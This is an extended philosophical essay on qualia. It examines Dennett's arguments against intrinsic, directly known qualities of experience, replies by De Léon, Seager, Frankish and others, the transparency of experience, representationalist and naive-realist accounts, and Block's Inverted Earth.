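Brain science might seem to offer a way out, and Dennett uses a case of adaptation to argue that it doesn't. Surgeons rewire Chase's taste buds so that sugar tastes salty and salt tastes sour. In time he recovers. He calls sugar sweet, no longer wants gravy on his ice cream, and passes every test. Suppose physiologists discover that he recovered through a change in how his brain retrieves memories for comparison. There are still two stories to tell:

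- His qualia are still abnormal, but his memories of how things used to taste have changed to match, so he notices nothing.
- The comparison with memory takes place just before the quale arises, and the change has given him back his old qualia.

In both stories, the man has the same physiology and sincerely reports that sugar tastes sweet. The stories differ only in whether the quale comes before or after the memory comparison.

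### The taste of the first sip

Dennett traces the trouble to the sharp line between a taste and a person's reactions to it, and suggests that perhaps Chase should drop that distinction. Chase's wife tells him not to be silly, since adding dislike changes the experience. An experienced beer drinker agrees, saying that nobody could like the taste of the first sip and that he would have given up beer if it had kept tasting like that. If he is right, beer isn't an acquired taste, because people don't come to enjoy the flavour of the first sip. They come to experience a different flavour, and the fact that they enjoy it guarantees that it is different.

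Chase and the beer drinker together give Dennett a dilemma:

1. Either a person's reactions to a taste help to make it the taste it is, or they don't.
2. If they do, the taste depends on its relation to those reactions, so it isn't intrinsic.
3. If they don't, the person can't tell a change of taste from a change of reaction, so she doesn't know the taste directly.
4. So no taste is both intrinsic and directly known, as the traditional concept requires.

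Dennett thinks most people have never decided between the options in the first step. If someone offered him a pill that would make him like cauliflower without changing its taste, he would suspect a contradiction. Yet if he took the pill and it worked, he would admit that cauliflower still tasted roughly the same, since it wouldn't taste like chocolate cake. When Chase thinks of "that taste", he may or may not include his old enjoyment of it, and he has never needed to choose.

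Many people feel that there must be a right answer even if Chase can't find it. Dennett replies by citing experiments, dating back to the 1890s, in which people wear spectacles that turn the visual scene upside down. After several days, they adapt well. Have they turned their visual field the right way up again, or turned the rest of their mind upside down to match? He thinks only a naive view of vision would require an answer. The question may have no answer, even though it sounds as if it must. But being upside down is plainly a relation, and his opponents deny that bitterness is one. *Dennett on Qualia and Consciousness* (1997), a critique of his work, raises another possibility, which is that someone who had fully adapted might be unable to answer because the brain had built the new visual world out of entirely new materials, so nobody could compare it directly with the old one.

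Dennett also argues that properties can look intrinsic when they aren't. Phenol-thio-urea tastes very bitter to three-quarters of people and of nothing to the rest, and the difference is inherited. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that selective breeding could make it bitter to everyone, or tasteless to everyone, without changing the chemical. So its bitterness is a relation between it and the people who taste it. People then tend to move the intrinsic property into the taster's head, reasoning that something must make the bitter effect different from the sour one. Dennett asks why that difference can't be relational too. A banknote is valuable because other people will accept it, and people don't think there must be something of intrinsic value behind it. This comparison shows only that tastes could be relational, but Dennett thinks it puts the burden of proof on anyone who says they are intrinsic.

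### Four patients

Dennett then discusses real people with impaired colour vision or colour naming, mostly after brain damage. He takes the cases from reports by Damasio and colleagues, Geschwind and Fusillo, and Meadows.

| Reported by | What the patient could do | What the patient could not do | What the patient noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damasio and colleagues (1980) | See shapes normally, and name colours on the right at once | Recognise or name any colour on the left | Everything on the left was in shades of grey |
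| Geschwind and Fusillo (1966) | Sort and match colours without error, match them to pictures of objects, and say what colour a named object is | Name a colour he saw, or pick out a colour from its name | Nothing wrong, and he never replied simply "I don't know" |
| Meadows (1974) | Guess the colour of dull or pale things about half the time, more often for reds than for blues and greens | Recognise and name colours reliably; he called bright blue things black | Everything looked black or grey, though he called one bright red object "a dirty smudgy red" |
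| Damasio and colleagues (1980) | See fine detail, with 20/20 vision | Choose her clothes without her husband's advice or, eight weeks later, recognise his face or their daughter's | Colours looked "drained out" and "not true" |

The first patient may not have lost his colour qualia on the left, despite what he said about greys. The second patient couldn't name colours but could still sort them perfectly, and nobody had tested whether the first could sort the colours on his left. If he could have, his colour experience might have been intact and his problem purely verbal. Anyone who finds that impossible is treating a patient's own report as decisive, which would also rule out what Dennett calls colour-vision hypochondria, in which someone sincerely complains that colours have faded and then passes every test. Dennett found that some philosophers had firm opinions about each case and that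 their opinions clashed.

De Léon (1997), in *The Qualities of Qualia*, defends the traditional concept and thinks these cases matter little, because people form their intuitions about experience from ordinary life with a healthy brain. Patterns that hold in normal cases can fail in abnormal ones without any mystery, just as shoppers behave differently when the shop is on fire. *Dennett on Qualia and Consciousness* likewise rejects the demand that a theory of qualia help to explain particular disorders, and compares it to a bad argument that Paul Churchland made against belief and desire. Both replies are reasonable, though the patients do show that naming, sorting and complaining can occur without one another, which matters to anyone who would use one of them as the sign of a quale. But the most obvious gap in the first case is that it lacks a sorting test, which is no evidence that there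 was nothing to find out.

### Does a bad memory matter?

De Léon's main reply is that Chase and the surgery patient are bad at comparing experiences at different times, but that apprehending qualia directly doesn't require being good at this. To apprehend a quale directly is to be aware of it now, without inference, so Chase can know how today's coffee tastes without knowing whether it tasted like that six years ago. De Léon cites William Seager, who holds that a person can't be unaware of her real qualitative state while she is aware of some qualitative state.

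Dennett often heard the reply that, whatever the arguments show, people still know how it is with them right now. He asks what follows from this knowledge. If nothing does, claiming to have it is as uninformative as claiming to know one's height and putting a hand on one's head to prove it.

Present experience can give people something to know, though perhaps not infallibly. Someone looking at a chessboard knows that half the squares look darker than the other half, and she doesn't need to compare the board with anything she saw last week. That is a real claim, so it could be false, and it seems that she could be wrong about it. A surgeon might interfere with whatever lets her compare the squares, and Dennett could then retell his story without mentioning memory.

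De Léon wouldn't accept that, because he says there is no gap at this level between how an experience is and how it seems. *Dennett on Qualia and Consciousness* allows the gap, arguing that a believer in qualia can say people sometimes misjudge how things seem to them. In a later book, Dennett mocked this as the "bizarre category of the objectively subjective", in which things seem a certain way to you even if they don't seem to seem that way. The paper replies that he misdescribes the view, which involves a mistaken judgement, not a second seeming. I can taste sourness and wrongly judge that I am tasting bitterness, just as I can misjudge the length of a table. This looks like the better defence, but it weakens the traditional concept's claim that we know our qualia directly.

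The relation between having an experience and knowing about it may cause trouble for other realists too. Shabasson (2024), in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, starts from the common view that consciousness has two components, a state that is like something for a person and the person's awareness of what it is like. He argues that four realist pictures of consciousness are all incoherent. He concludes that phenomenal realism itself is incoherent, which is a much broader claim than an objection to the traditional concept.

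### Facts that nobody can check

De Léon suspects that Dennett relies on verificationism, roughly the view that a claim is meaningful only if evidence could settle whether it is true. Following Seager, he answers that this standard applies to what people can know and is a poor guide to what exists. Nobody will ever find out how many hairs Julius Caesar had on his head when he crossed the Rubicon, but he had some number. Similarly, one of the two stories about Chase's recovery could be true even if nobody could ever tell which.

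The reply works against the adaptation case if Dennett means the case to show that there is no fact about where the quale comes in. It doesn't work against the dilemma. On the traditional concept, people know their qualia directly, and anyone who accepts this should worry if they can't tell whether their qualia have changed, even if they think there can be facts that nobody can check. The problem is less serious for someone who doesn't claim that people know their qualia directly.

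De Léon also doubts that the two kinds of story would be impossible to tell apart. He imagines a juggler called Jonas, whose 28 balls are alike except in colour. Suppose surgeons have altered Jonas's memory comparison, and his qualia arise only after it. Since only colour distinguishes the balls, his brain might compare the ball he picks up with different remembered balls from one moment to the next. The ball might then keep changing colour for him, and his act would fail. This wouldn't happen if his qualia came before the comparison. The example shows that Dennett can't just assume that his rival stories predict the same behaviour, but, as De Léon admits, it doesn't show that Dennett couldn't fill in the details so that they did.

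A related charge is that Dennett begs the question. Williams and Barwich (2025), in *Science as Intuition Pump*, report that by his own argument, an account with qualia and an account with only dispositions to react fit the same introspective evidence, yet he treats this as a reason to prefer the second. They defend him by denying that philosophers should settle such questions in isolation. On their reading, he holds that people should revise their concepts along with the best current science, and that intuitions about experience have no special authority. That might justify preferring his account, but only to people who already think that science favours it, and it doesn't show that the concept of qualia is confused.

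### Is liking a beer part of its taste?

The other half of the dilemma depends on the beer drinker's claim that the taste has changed, which De Léon sees no need to accept. People might come to like the same taste they had at the first sip. But Seager points out that even if the taste has changed, years of drinking may simply have *caused* the change. A property can have causes and still be intrinsic. For example, when a coppersmith hammers a bowl into a new shape, that shape is still intrinsic to the bowl.

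Dennett needs the stronger claim that enjoying the beer is part of what it is for the beer to taste that way. Even then, the second step of the dilemma holds only if the enjoyment lies outside the experience. A disposition to order another pint does lie outside it, but a felt pleasure might be part of it, alongside the bitterness and the fizz. The quality of the whole experience would then depend on its parts, as the squareness of a tile depends on its sides, and could still be intrinsic. So someone who believes in compound experiences can agree with Chase's wife that adding dislike changes the experience, and also with Chase that something in the taste has stayed the same. The example then no longer shows that tastes are relational, although Dennett could still ask how Chase knows which part is which, which is the problem of knowledge again.

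### Unclear or empty?

Even if Dennett is right that people have never decided whether "that taste" includes their reactions to it, it doesn't follow that "there simply are no qualia at all," because an undecided concept can still refer to something real. Before Newton, people didn't clearly distinguish mass from weight, so their concept of heaviness didn't settle whether a stone would be just as heavy on the Moon. Stones still had both mass and weight. Chase's "that taste" might likewise cover two real things.

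Dennett half concedes this in a note, where he writes that the choice between denying that something exists and saying what it really is is often a tactical one about how best to enlighten confused people. He chooses denial because he thinks anything worth keeping would be too unlike what people mean by qualia. He also points out that "intrinsic" has no accepted definition. David Lewis, who tried hard to find one and failed, still thought it would be absurd to give up the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic properties. De Léon agrees that the term is hard to define but doesn't see that as an argument against intrinsic qualities.

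Dennett replaces ineffable qualities with properties that are merely very hard to describe. He had read in a bird book that an osprey's cry is a series of short, sharp, cheeping whistles, but when he heard one, he felt that the sound had something no description could capture. He compares this to a spies' trick in which two agents tear a Jell-O box in half and each keep a piece, so that they can recognise each other later. The torn edge is too complicated to describe or copy, so the only practical way to say what shape fits it is to point to the piece and say "whatever matches this". He thinks people do something similar with their experiences, referring to a complicated public property of the sound through their own ability to recognise it. On this account, Chase and Sanborn disagree about whether the same coffee still sets off the same detectors in them, and ordinary tests can provide evidence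 about that.

De Léon reports a good counterexample from Seager. Astronauts in orbit sometimes see brief flashes when energetic particles hit a few receptors in the eye. Such a flash carries very little information, yet it seems as hard to convey to a blind person as a sunset. If so, complexity can't be the whole reason people find experiences impossible to describe. Seager also doubts that being slightly drunk is a matter of detecting anything, though it has a feel.

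### Diet qualia

Many critics share Block's complaint about the definition and think Dennett attacked a straw man. De Léon points out that Dennett himself introduces qualia as "the ways things seem to us". People have that idea before they hear of the four properties, so showing that nothing has those properties wouldn't refute it. *Dennett on Qualia and Consciousness* defends a similarly modest view, that perception normally gives rise to particular, personal, subjective qualities, and leaves open whether these are physical.

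Dennett anticipates the objection and answers it by considering Shoemaker's definition of qualia as the phenomenal features that make experiences alike or different. He asks what "phenomenal" adds. If it just means features other than what an experience represents, the firing of neurons would count. If those features must also be noticeable by introspection, Dennett's visual experiences would be phenomenally alike whenever they made him think about going to bed. He suspects that anyone who tries to rule out such cases will end up appealing to ineffable, private qualities again.

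Frankish (2012), in *Quining diet qualia*, turned this suspicion into a general argument. He distinguishes three notions and names them like soft drinks:

- *Classic qualia* are qualities of experience that are intrinsic, ineffable and subjective.
- *Diet qualia* are just the subjective feel of experience, with none of those claims built in.
- *Zero qualia* are whatever properties of an experience dispose a person to judge that it has classic qualia.

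Physicalists often reject classic qualia and say that everyone must at least accept diet qualia. Frankish thinks the diet notion has no content of its own. Suppose an experience of coffee had only zero qualia. The drinker would sincerely judge that the coffee had a rich taste that she couldn't put into words. The obvious thing missing would be the feel of the experience, but he can't see what a feel would be if it weren't intrinsic, ineffable and subjective. A physicalist might say that diet qualia only *seem* to have those properties. If seeming is a disposition to judge, though, these are zero qualia, and if it is something more, he thinks they can only be classic qualia again. *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?* agrees that there is no stable middle ground between classic and zero qualia, because philosophers conceive of phenomenal properties in direct opposition to physical ones.

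Schwitzgebel's definition by example is the best reply. He accepts that replacing "phenomenal" with a near-synonym such as "qualia" wouldn't help, because Frankish's dilemma would apply to that word too. On his definition, the concept gets its content from what the taste of a drink and a sudden fear have in common and the growth of a fingernail lacks. People once formed the concept of heat in a similar way, from fires and hot stones, and many scientists later took heat to be a fluid. If a sceptic had asked those scientists what heat could be, other than a fluid or whatever made people believe in the fluid, they might have had no answer. Yet "heat" had a content of its own and turned out to refer to the motion of molecules. Similarly, people can have a concept of how things feel without being able to say what a feel is.

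This reply rescues the minimal concept but doesn't prove that there is anything beyond zero qualia, which might be all the examples have in common. In *Not Disillusioned*, Frankish (2016) treats it as an open question whether conscious experience involves phenomenal properties or only an illusion of them.

### Saying nothing about qualia

Mandik (2016), in *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism*, thinks even Frankish claims too much. Mathematicians define the technical terms they introduce, but philosophers explain "phenomenal" by "qualitative", "qualitative" by "feely", and all of these by "what-it's-like", and Mandik learns next to nothing from this circle. He also sees no sign that pop stars who sing about knowing what it's like to fall in love are attributing a peculiar kind of property to a mental state. His "qualia quietism" is the view that these terms have so little content that neither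 asserting nor denying that qualia exist is informative.

A believer in qualia might look inward and say that she means properties like *that*. Mandik answers with an example from Wittgenstein, in which everyone has a box that only they can look into, and everyone calls what is in their box a "beetle". The boxes could all contain different things, and some could be empty, and people would still use the word in the same way. Dennett quotes Wittgenstein's conclusion that the thing in the box "cancels out, whatever it is". Wittgenstein hedged by saying that it was "not a something, but not a nothing either", while Dennett takes the more radical view that there are no such properties at all. Mandik won't even deny that there are, and he replies "No comment" when asked what people are affirming or denying when they argue about qualia.

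Schwitzgebel's examples help here too, because they don't define one technical term by another. People would also mostly agree about how to sort new cases. They would put a stubbed toe with the fear, and the kidneys' filtering of blood with fingernail growth. So much agreement would be surprising if everyone's beetle were different. Mandik could answer that the agreement shows only that people share the ordinary notion of conscious experience, which he is happy to use, and that "qualia" adds nothing to it. He may be right that the word adds nothing, but on the minimal concept "qualia" was only ever meant to express that ordinary notion.

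Mandik has since become dissatisfied with his wording. According to Closer To Truth's *Mandik's Qualia Quietism*, he doesn't want people to think that he regards "qualia" as meaningless. In a 2025 restatement, he complains that some philosophers use the word for properties of experiences, others for the experiences themselves, and others for the things experienced. He recommends dropping the word and asking more precise questions. One of them is whether a person who sees something red is ever aware of properties of her own mental state, or only of properties of the red thing, which is a clear question that dropping the word doesn't answer.

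## Whether the qualities belong to experiences or to what is experienced

Suppose a woman looks at a tomato and says, "The tomato looks red to me." She has mentioned the tomato, herself, and a colour the tomato appears to have. A philosopher might restate this as "She has an experience of red", then as "There is a redness in her experience", and then ask what this inner redness is and how a grey brain could produce it. Critics of qualia suspect that the inner redness, which she never mentioned, was created by the rewording, and that there is no such thing to explain. Their worry is about reification, which means treating a way of speaking as if it named a separate thing.

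Turning a verb into a noun is often harmless. A man who limps has a limp, and his doctor can sensibly ask what causes it. She would be mistaken only if she looked for the limp as something he had in addition to an uneven walk. So besides pointing out the change of grammar, the critics need to show that people who ask about the inner redness have assumed something the original remark gave them no reason to believe.

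### From looking red to being red

The sense-datum theorists made the assumption openly. Their argument from illusion can start with someone who sees a round plate at an angle:

1. The plate looks elliptical to her.
2. If something looks elliptical to her, she is aware of something that is elliptical.
3. The plate is not elliptical.
4. So she is aware of something other than the plate.

Howard Robinson, who defends the second step, calls its general version the Phenomenal Principle. Nobody would apply it everywhere. If a house looks abandoned but has people living in it, we don't conclude that something else must be abandoned. The principle is more tempting for shapes and colours, because they seem to be right in front of the viewer.

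The view that these qualities belong to something non-physical is most tempting when no physical object is there to have them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* imagines a man called Bertie, who sees a red flashbulb go off and then has a green after-image. Nothing in the room or in his brain is green. Yet he seems to be experiencing something green, so that thing seems to be non-physical.

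In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), U. T. Place argued that this reasoning commits the "phenomenological fallacy", the mistake of supposing that someone who describes how things look is describing the literal properties of objects on an internal cinema screen. Place thought that we first learn to describe the things around us and then use those descriptions for our experiences. When Bertie calls his after-image green, he means that he is having the sort of experience he normally has when he looks at green light. Nothing green has to exist, so a physiologist needs to explain only why Bertie's brain is doing what it usually does when he looks at green light.

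Place eliminates the green object but doesn't obviously eliminate qualia. He says that the two experiences are of the same sort. A defender of qualia can ask what makes them so, and will answer that they share a felt quality, which needn't itself be green. The fallacy therefore counts against the view that something in the mind is literally green, but it doesn't refute the intrinsic concept.

Other critics objected to the nouns. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle noted that people readily say a round plate looks elliptical, but would hesitate to say they see "an elliptical look" of the plate. The neuroscientist M. R. Bennett and the philosopher P. M. S. Hacker made a similar complaint about "what it is like" in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003). If a friend asks what it was like to see the Grand Canyon, she wants to know how you found it, and "breathtaking" is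 a good answer. If she asks what it was like to see a lamp post, you would probably say it wasn't like anything in particular. Bennett and Hacker think seeing a lamp post differs from seeing a postbox in what the person sees, not in a special feel that goes with each.

Even the word "for" in "what it is like for her" can mislead. In *Rosenthal on Mental Qualities*, Byrne updates an example from the philosopher Paul Snowdon. Someone who asks what it will be like for the United Kingdom to leave the European Union wants to know how leaving will affect the country, and doesn't suppose that the country is aware of its own mental states.

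These points are about ordinary English, but philosophers since Nagel have given "what it is like" a special use, and Schwitzgebel's list of examples can give the phrase a meaning without relying on grammar. Still, the critics are right that the noun is no evidence that experiences have qualities of their own. The obvious place to look for such evidence is experience itself.

### Eloise and the tree

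Harman (1990), in *The intrinsic quality of experience*, predicted that anyone who looked for intrinsic qualities in their own experience would find none. He was defending functionalism against three arguments, including the inverted spectrum and one about a person blind from birth that resembles Jackson's story of Mary. He thought all three confused properties of what someone experiences with properties of her experience. Similarly, a painting of a unicorn with four legs does not itself have legs.

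That distinction isn't enough, because the two sets of properties can overlap. Demircioglu (2020), in *Harman on Mental Paint and the Transparency of Experience*, points out that if the unicorn in the painting is white, the paint that represents it is white too. Perhaps redness likewise belongs both to the tomato and to the experience. Harman therefore also appealed to what people notice. He asks us to imagine Eloise, who is looking at a tree:

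1. Eloise experiences the colours she sees as features of the tree and its surroundings.
2. When she tries to attend to her experience instead, she finds only features of the tree, including how it is placed relative to her.
3. So she isn't aware of any intrinsic features of her experience.
4. So functionalism, which leaves those features out, leaves out nothing that she is aware of.

Harman uses the term "mental paint" for the features Eloise can't find when she looks at a tree. If she looks at a painting of a unicorn, she can turn her attention from the unicorn to the paint, but with the tree there is nothing comparable to turn to. Philosophers call this the transparency of experience.

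The argument supports at most the claim that introspection finds no qualities of experience, not that there are none. If Eloise's experience is a brain state, it has many intrinsic features she will never find by introspection, such as its chemistry, and Harman can accept that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that to conclude there are no such qualities, someone would have to add that any further mental qualities of an experience would be open to introspection. Peirce would have rejected this premise, since he thought a man could see everything in one intense green without noticing it.

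The claim about introspection can be challenged. Amy Kind distinguishes the view that people can't attend to qualities of their experiences from the view that they find it very difficult or rarely do it. Eloise might fail today whichever view is true. Block's reply is better. He agrees that introspection doesn't present qualia to us *as* intrinsic properties of experience, but we know by introspection what it is like to see blue. If what it is like consists in intrinsic properties of the experience, then we are aware of those properties whether or not we know what they are, just as a child who watches a whale is watching a mammal even if she thinks it is a fish.

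Block concludes that introspection can't settle whether the qualities belong to experiences, and that we need a theory to decide. I think he is right, but this creates a problem for his own side. Defenders of qualia often begin by telling people to look inward and notice the qualities of their experiences. If Block is right, those people might be noticing qualities of the objects they perceive, such as the color of a tomato.

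### Three places to put the redness

If the redness isn't in the experience, we still need to know where it is, and what happens to it when someone hallucinates a tomato.

Representationalists say that redness is a property that the experience represents the tomato as having. If the tomato is real and ripe, it has that property. If the person is hallucinating, nothing has it, and the experience is false, as a newspaper report of a resignation can be. Bertie's experience represents a green blob in the room, but there is no such blob. This is no stranger than Ponce de León's search for the Fountain of Youth, an example of Harman's that Klaassen discusses in *On Gilbert Harman's The Intrinsic Quality of Experience*. Ponce de León was looking for a fountain, not an idea in his own mind, even though the fountain didn't exist.

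Adam Pautz gives a more positive reason for thinking that hallucinations involve colours. Suppose someone who has never seen colours hallucinates a red ellipse, an orange circle and a green square. She could learn from this that red is more like orange than like green. So the experience seems to make her aware of the colours themselves, even though nothing in front of her has them.

Representing redness is not enough to make something look red, since you can represent it by saying "red" or by sending the word in Morse code. Representationalists therefore add a condition. Tye requires that the representation not depend on the person's concepts, and that it be "poised" to affect what she believes and wants. William Lycan appeals to its functional role. Uriah Kriegel objects that the added condition then provides the important part of the explanation, since it separates representations that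 feel like something from those that don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the hard part was finding a place for Bertie's green, and that representation does this. But this may not explain why seeing green feels like anything.

Naive realists think that representationalists give up too much. They hold that when you see a tomato, the tomato itself is part of your experience, and the redness you are aware of belongs to the tomato. John Campbell treats experience as a relation between a perceiver, an object and a standpoint, which includes the distance, the angle and the sense the perceiver is using. This neatly explains why Eloise finds only the tree.

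Hallucinations are a problem for naive realists, who have to deny that a hallucination has the same felt character as seeing the real thing, even if the person can't tell them apart. M. G. F. Martin says that a hallucination of a red triangle is characterised only by the fact that the person can't distinguish it from seeing one. But a dog can't judge whether hallucinating a bone is the same as seeing a squirrel, so in one clear sense it can't distinguish the two, though they surely feel different. Illusions are also a problem. In the Müller-Lyer figure, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and the figure contains no unequal lines for the experience to consist of.

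Adverbialism, which Roderick Chisholm and Wilfrid Sellars developed, is the most direct answer to the worry about reification. Someone who dances a waltz is dancing in a certain way, and the waltz isn't a second thing in addition to the dancer. Similarly, Bertie senses greenly rather than standing in a relation to a green thing, and a person who sees or hallucinates a tomato senses redly.

Frank Jackson raised the many-property problem for adverbialism. Suppose Ann sees a red square beside a green circle. The adverbialist says that she senses redly, squarely, greenly and roundly. If she instead saw a green square beside a red circle, the adverbialist would use the same four adverbs, even though the two experiences are different.

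The adverbialist might say that in the first case Ann senses "red-squarely" and "green-roundly". If "red-squarely" is a single adverb with no parts, it no longer follows that Ann senses redly, and we can no longer explain what her experience of a red square has in common with her experience of a red circle. If the adverb does have parts, something must pair "red" with "square" rather than "round". The natural explanation is that one thing is both red and square, but adverbialists were trying to avoid positing such a thing.

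### Mental qualities in theories of perception

The worry about reification also applies to scientific theories. In 1933 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that every sensation has a quality, which marks it as red, yellow, bitter or cold. Byrne, in *Sensory Qualities, Sensible Qualities, Sensational Qualities*, finds a similar shift from the qualities of things to the qualities of sensations in a book by Austen Clark, which Byrne otherwise admires. Clark introduces "sensory qualities" with the smell of lilacs, the warmth of the rising sun and the taste of honey. But the smell of lilacs is either a property of the flowers or a gas they give off, and either way it is in the flower bed. Clark then says that sensory qualities belong to sensations, the inner states by which we perceive things. Later he gives a red colour as an example of a sensory quality, and treats the psychologists' ordering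 of colours by hue, saturation and brightness as an ordering of such qualities.

Byrne doubts that we are aware of sensations in Clark's sense. When you notice a twinge in your elbow, the twinge seems to be a disturbance in the elbow, but your experience of the twinge doesn't seem to be there. If we call both "sensations", it is easy to assume that because we notice the twinge, we also notice the experience of it.

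David Rosenthal is more careful. He says that an experience of a tomato isn't red in the way the tomato is, but has a "mental quality" that corresponds to red. We can call this quality mental red. He also holds that mental states are conscious when we have suitable thoughts about being in them, so a person who consciously sees a tomato has a thought about her mental red. Byrne argues that there is no such quality:

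1. If there are mental qualities, "red" has two meanings, one for tomatoes and one for experiences.
2. "Red" doesn't have these two meanings.
3. So there are no mental qualities.

For the second step, Byrne points out that hardly anyone except philosophers says "red experience", and that philosophers seem to use it as an idiom, like "red tape". People do talk about red after-images, but they can say that an after-image is exactly the same shade as a tomato. The comparison would sound odd if "red" had two meanings, just as it sounds odd to say that you and a low-carb diet are both healthy.

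The first step is the weaker one, since English has no word for many properties. Byrne acknowledges this but replies that Rosenthal can't appeal to it. If we think about our mental qualities whenever we consciously see something, they can't be hard to notice, and we would expect to have words for them. The argument is therefore good against Rosenthal, but it doesn't work against a psychologist who hypothesises mental qualities to explain how people sort colour samples and doesn't claim that anyone can find them by introspection.

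That psychologist does have to answer another of Byrne's objections, the many-property problem again. If you see a red marble and a green one, your state has both mental red and mental green, although these are supposed to be as unlike as red and green. And if seeing one red marble and seeing two both involve mental red, it isn't clear how the experiences differ in colour. The best answer is probably that the experience has a part for each marble, and each part has its own quality. Adverbialists could say something similar about Ann's square and circle. But anyone who gives this answer accepts that an ordinary visual experience is compound.

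Byrne also argues against an older theory, which he finds in Thomas Reid. On this theory, when a tomato looks red to someone, it causes a reddish sensation in her, and she comes to believe that it has the power to cause such sensations. But if she suspects a trick of the light, the tomato will still look red to her, even though she doesn't believe that it is. Someone who brushes against a nettle and blames the pain on a bee also has a sensation without such a belief about the nettle, but the nettle doesn't appear painful to her in the way that the tomato appears red. So a bare sensation isn't enough to make a tomato look red. Rosenthal avoids this objection because he thinks mental red *represents* the colour of the tomato.

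### Trees, blur and bad moods

Defenders of qualia have tried to find experiences that differ in how they feel but not in what they represent. Christopher Peacocke's best-known example is a view of two trees. Your experience represents them as equally tall, but the closer one takes up more of your visual field. Peacocke thinks you feel this difference even though your experience doesn't represent the trees themselves as differing in a matching way.

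Representationalists have several replies. Byrne notes that the experience represents one tree as farther away. Tye thinks it also represents the nearer tree as taking up a larger angle from where you stand. Susanna Schellenberg says that we see properties things have relative to our situation, and see their real sizes through these properties. I think this is enough to answer Peacocke. How big a tree looks from a place is a fact about the tree and that place, and Harman had already granted that Eloise can notice facts of that kind.

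Blurred vision is a harder case for the view that the qualities belong to what is experienced. When you take off your glasses, the page doesn't seem to have become fuzzy. A. D. Smith imagines a short-sighted person whose sight gradually becomes perfect. That person would take the change to be in his experience, not in the things around him. Tye replies that blurred vision gives you less information. With good glasses, you can see exactly where the fuzzy edges in a blurry painting are, but without them you can't see exactly where the edges in a sharp painting are. This reply is plausible, and it explains why the two cases feel different.

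Paul Boghossian and David Velleman argue from double vision instead. If you press the side of one eyeball, you can see a line of print twice, but you don't see the page as having two identical lines on it. They conclude that we can describe your experience only by mentioning patches of colour in your visual field. A representationalist can say that the experience represents two lines, but you know there is only one. Boghossian and Velleman would answer that you can't make the page look as if it has two lines, even if you try.

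In an example from Bernhard Nickel, you look at the middle of a grid of nine squares and see either the corners and centre as prominent, or the other four squares. Your eyes don't move, and the grid doesn't seem to change. Some representationalists say that the experience represents some squares as having a property, "prominence". This may be true, but it is a risky way to argue, because if every felt difference counts as a difference in what an experience represents just because someone feels it, no example could count against the theory.

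Moods are the hardest cases, because they often don't seem to be about anything. You can wake up depressed, but not about your job or your marriage. Representationalists suggest that elation represents your surroundings as beautiful and exciting, and that free-floating anxiety represents something bad as about to happen. Even if they are right, this content seems to make up only a small part of how the mood feels. Lycan accepts that the overall feel of some states includes more than the qualities they represent, and thinks the rest is a matter of function. That answer is incompatible with the claim that how a state feels consists entirely in what it represents, though it might satisfy a physicalist.

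### Inverted Earth

The examples so far were supposed to keep the content the same and change the feel. *Inverted Earth* (Block 1990) does the opposite, with a story that Block credits to Harman. Inverted Earth is a planet like ours, except that everything has the complementary colour. The sky is yellow and the grass is red, and the colour words are also swapped, so the people there call their yellow sky "blue".

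Scientists drug a man, put colour-inverting lenses in his eyes, recolour his skin and take him to Inverted Earth, where he replaces his double. When he wakes up and looks at the yellow sky, the lenses make his brain respond as it used to respond to a blue one. He notices no change and says that the sky is blue, and everyone agrees.

At first he is wrong, because he still means blue by "blue". But after enough years of talking to the locals about their sky, he will mean what they mean, which is yellow. Block thinks that what his visual experience represents will change too, because the state he is in when he looks at the sky now normally goes with yellow things. The argument is then:

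1. What it is like for him to see the sky never changes.
2. What his experience represents changes from blue to yellow.
3. So what it is like to have an experience isn't the same thing as what it represents.

Block thinks this argument is better than the one from the inverted spectrum. One advantage is that the man on Inverted Earth has no responses to relearn, unlike the person in Block's story about surgically swapped colours.

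The "visual change question", as Bain (2007) calls it in *Color, Externalism, and Switch Cases*, is whether the colour content of the man's experience would change. The table shows how Block and his critics would describe the man's situation after many years.

| Position | What his experience represents the sky as | What it is like for him to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Yellow | The same as on Earth |
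| The biological reply | Blue, mistakenly | The same as on Earth |
| The externalist reply | Yellow | Different, though he can't tell |
| The two-contents reply | Yellow in one sense, unchanged in another | The same as on Earth |

On the biological reply, a visual state represents whatever it evolved to track. The man's state evolved to track blue things, so it goes on representing blue however long he lives under a yellow sky. Tye, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls this perhaps the simplest reply but says it has a problem with Swampman, Donald Davidson's imagined replica of a person, formed by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman's states didn't evolve, so on this reply they would represent nothing and he would feel nothing, even though he is molecule for molecule like someone who has feelings.

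Dretske, Tye and Lycan have defended the externalist reply that the sky does come to look different to the man. Block objects that the man remembers the sky on each of his past birthdays, and that it has always looked the same to him. The externalists answer that the contents of his memories have changed along with the meanings of his words. On their view, when he thinks, "The sky looks as blue as it did thirty years ago," he now means yellow by "blue," and the thought is false.

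Dennett's coffee tasters also couldn't rely on memory to tell them whether a taste had changed, but nothing has gone wrong in this man's brain. The externalist has to say that the feel of an experience can turn into its opposite just because the person has moved. The change is also hard to imagine. A gradual shift from blue to yellow would presumably pass through green, and nobody thinks the sky would look green to him for a while. Externalists answer that his *beliefs* about the sky wouldn't pass through green either. But a word can refer partly to blue and partly to yellow while its meaning is changing, and I can't imagine an experience divided in that way.

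David Chalmers and Georges Rey think that experiences also have a kind of content that depends only on what is inside the person. That content would stay the same when the man moved, and could keep matching the feel. This may be the most natural way for a representationalist to accept Block's description of the case. But the inner content could turn out to simply be a quale. To avoid this, its defenders need to say what it represents without mentioning how the experience feels.

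Inverted Earth works best against people who think that content depends on a person's surroundings, and I think it works fairly well against them. Even if Block is right, the thought experiment shows only that experiences with different contents can feel the same, whereas the examples of the trees and the blurred page were meant to show that experiences with the same content can feel different.

### If feel and content can't be separated, and if they can

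If feel and content can't be separated, nothing fits the intrinsic concept of qualia. Someone who attends to the bitterness of her coffee is attending to a property the coffee appears to have, though she still has qualia in the minimal sense. Byrne suggests that much of the mystery of consciousness depends on believing in qualities of experience, and might disappear if we stopped. I doubt it would, because even if Mary learned exactly what an experience of red represents before leaving her room, it would still be hard to believe that she knew what it was like to have one.

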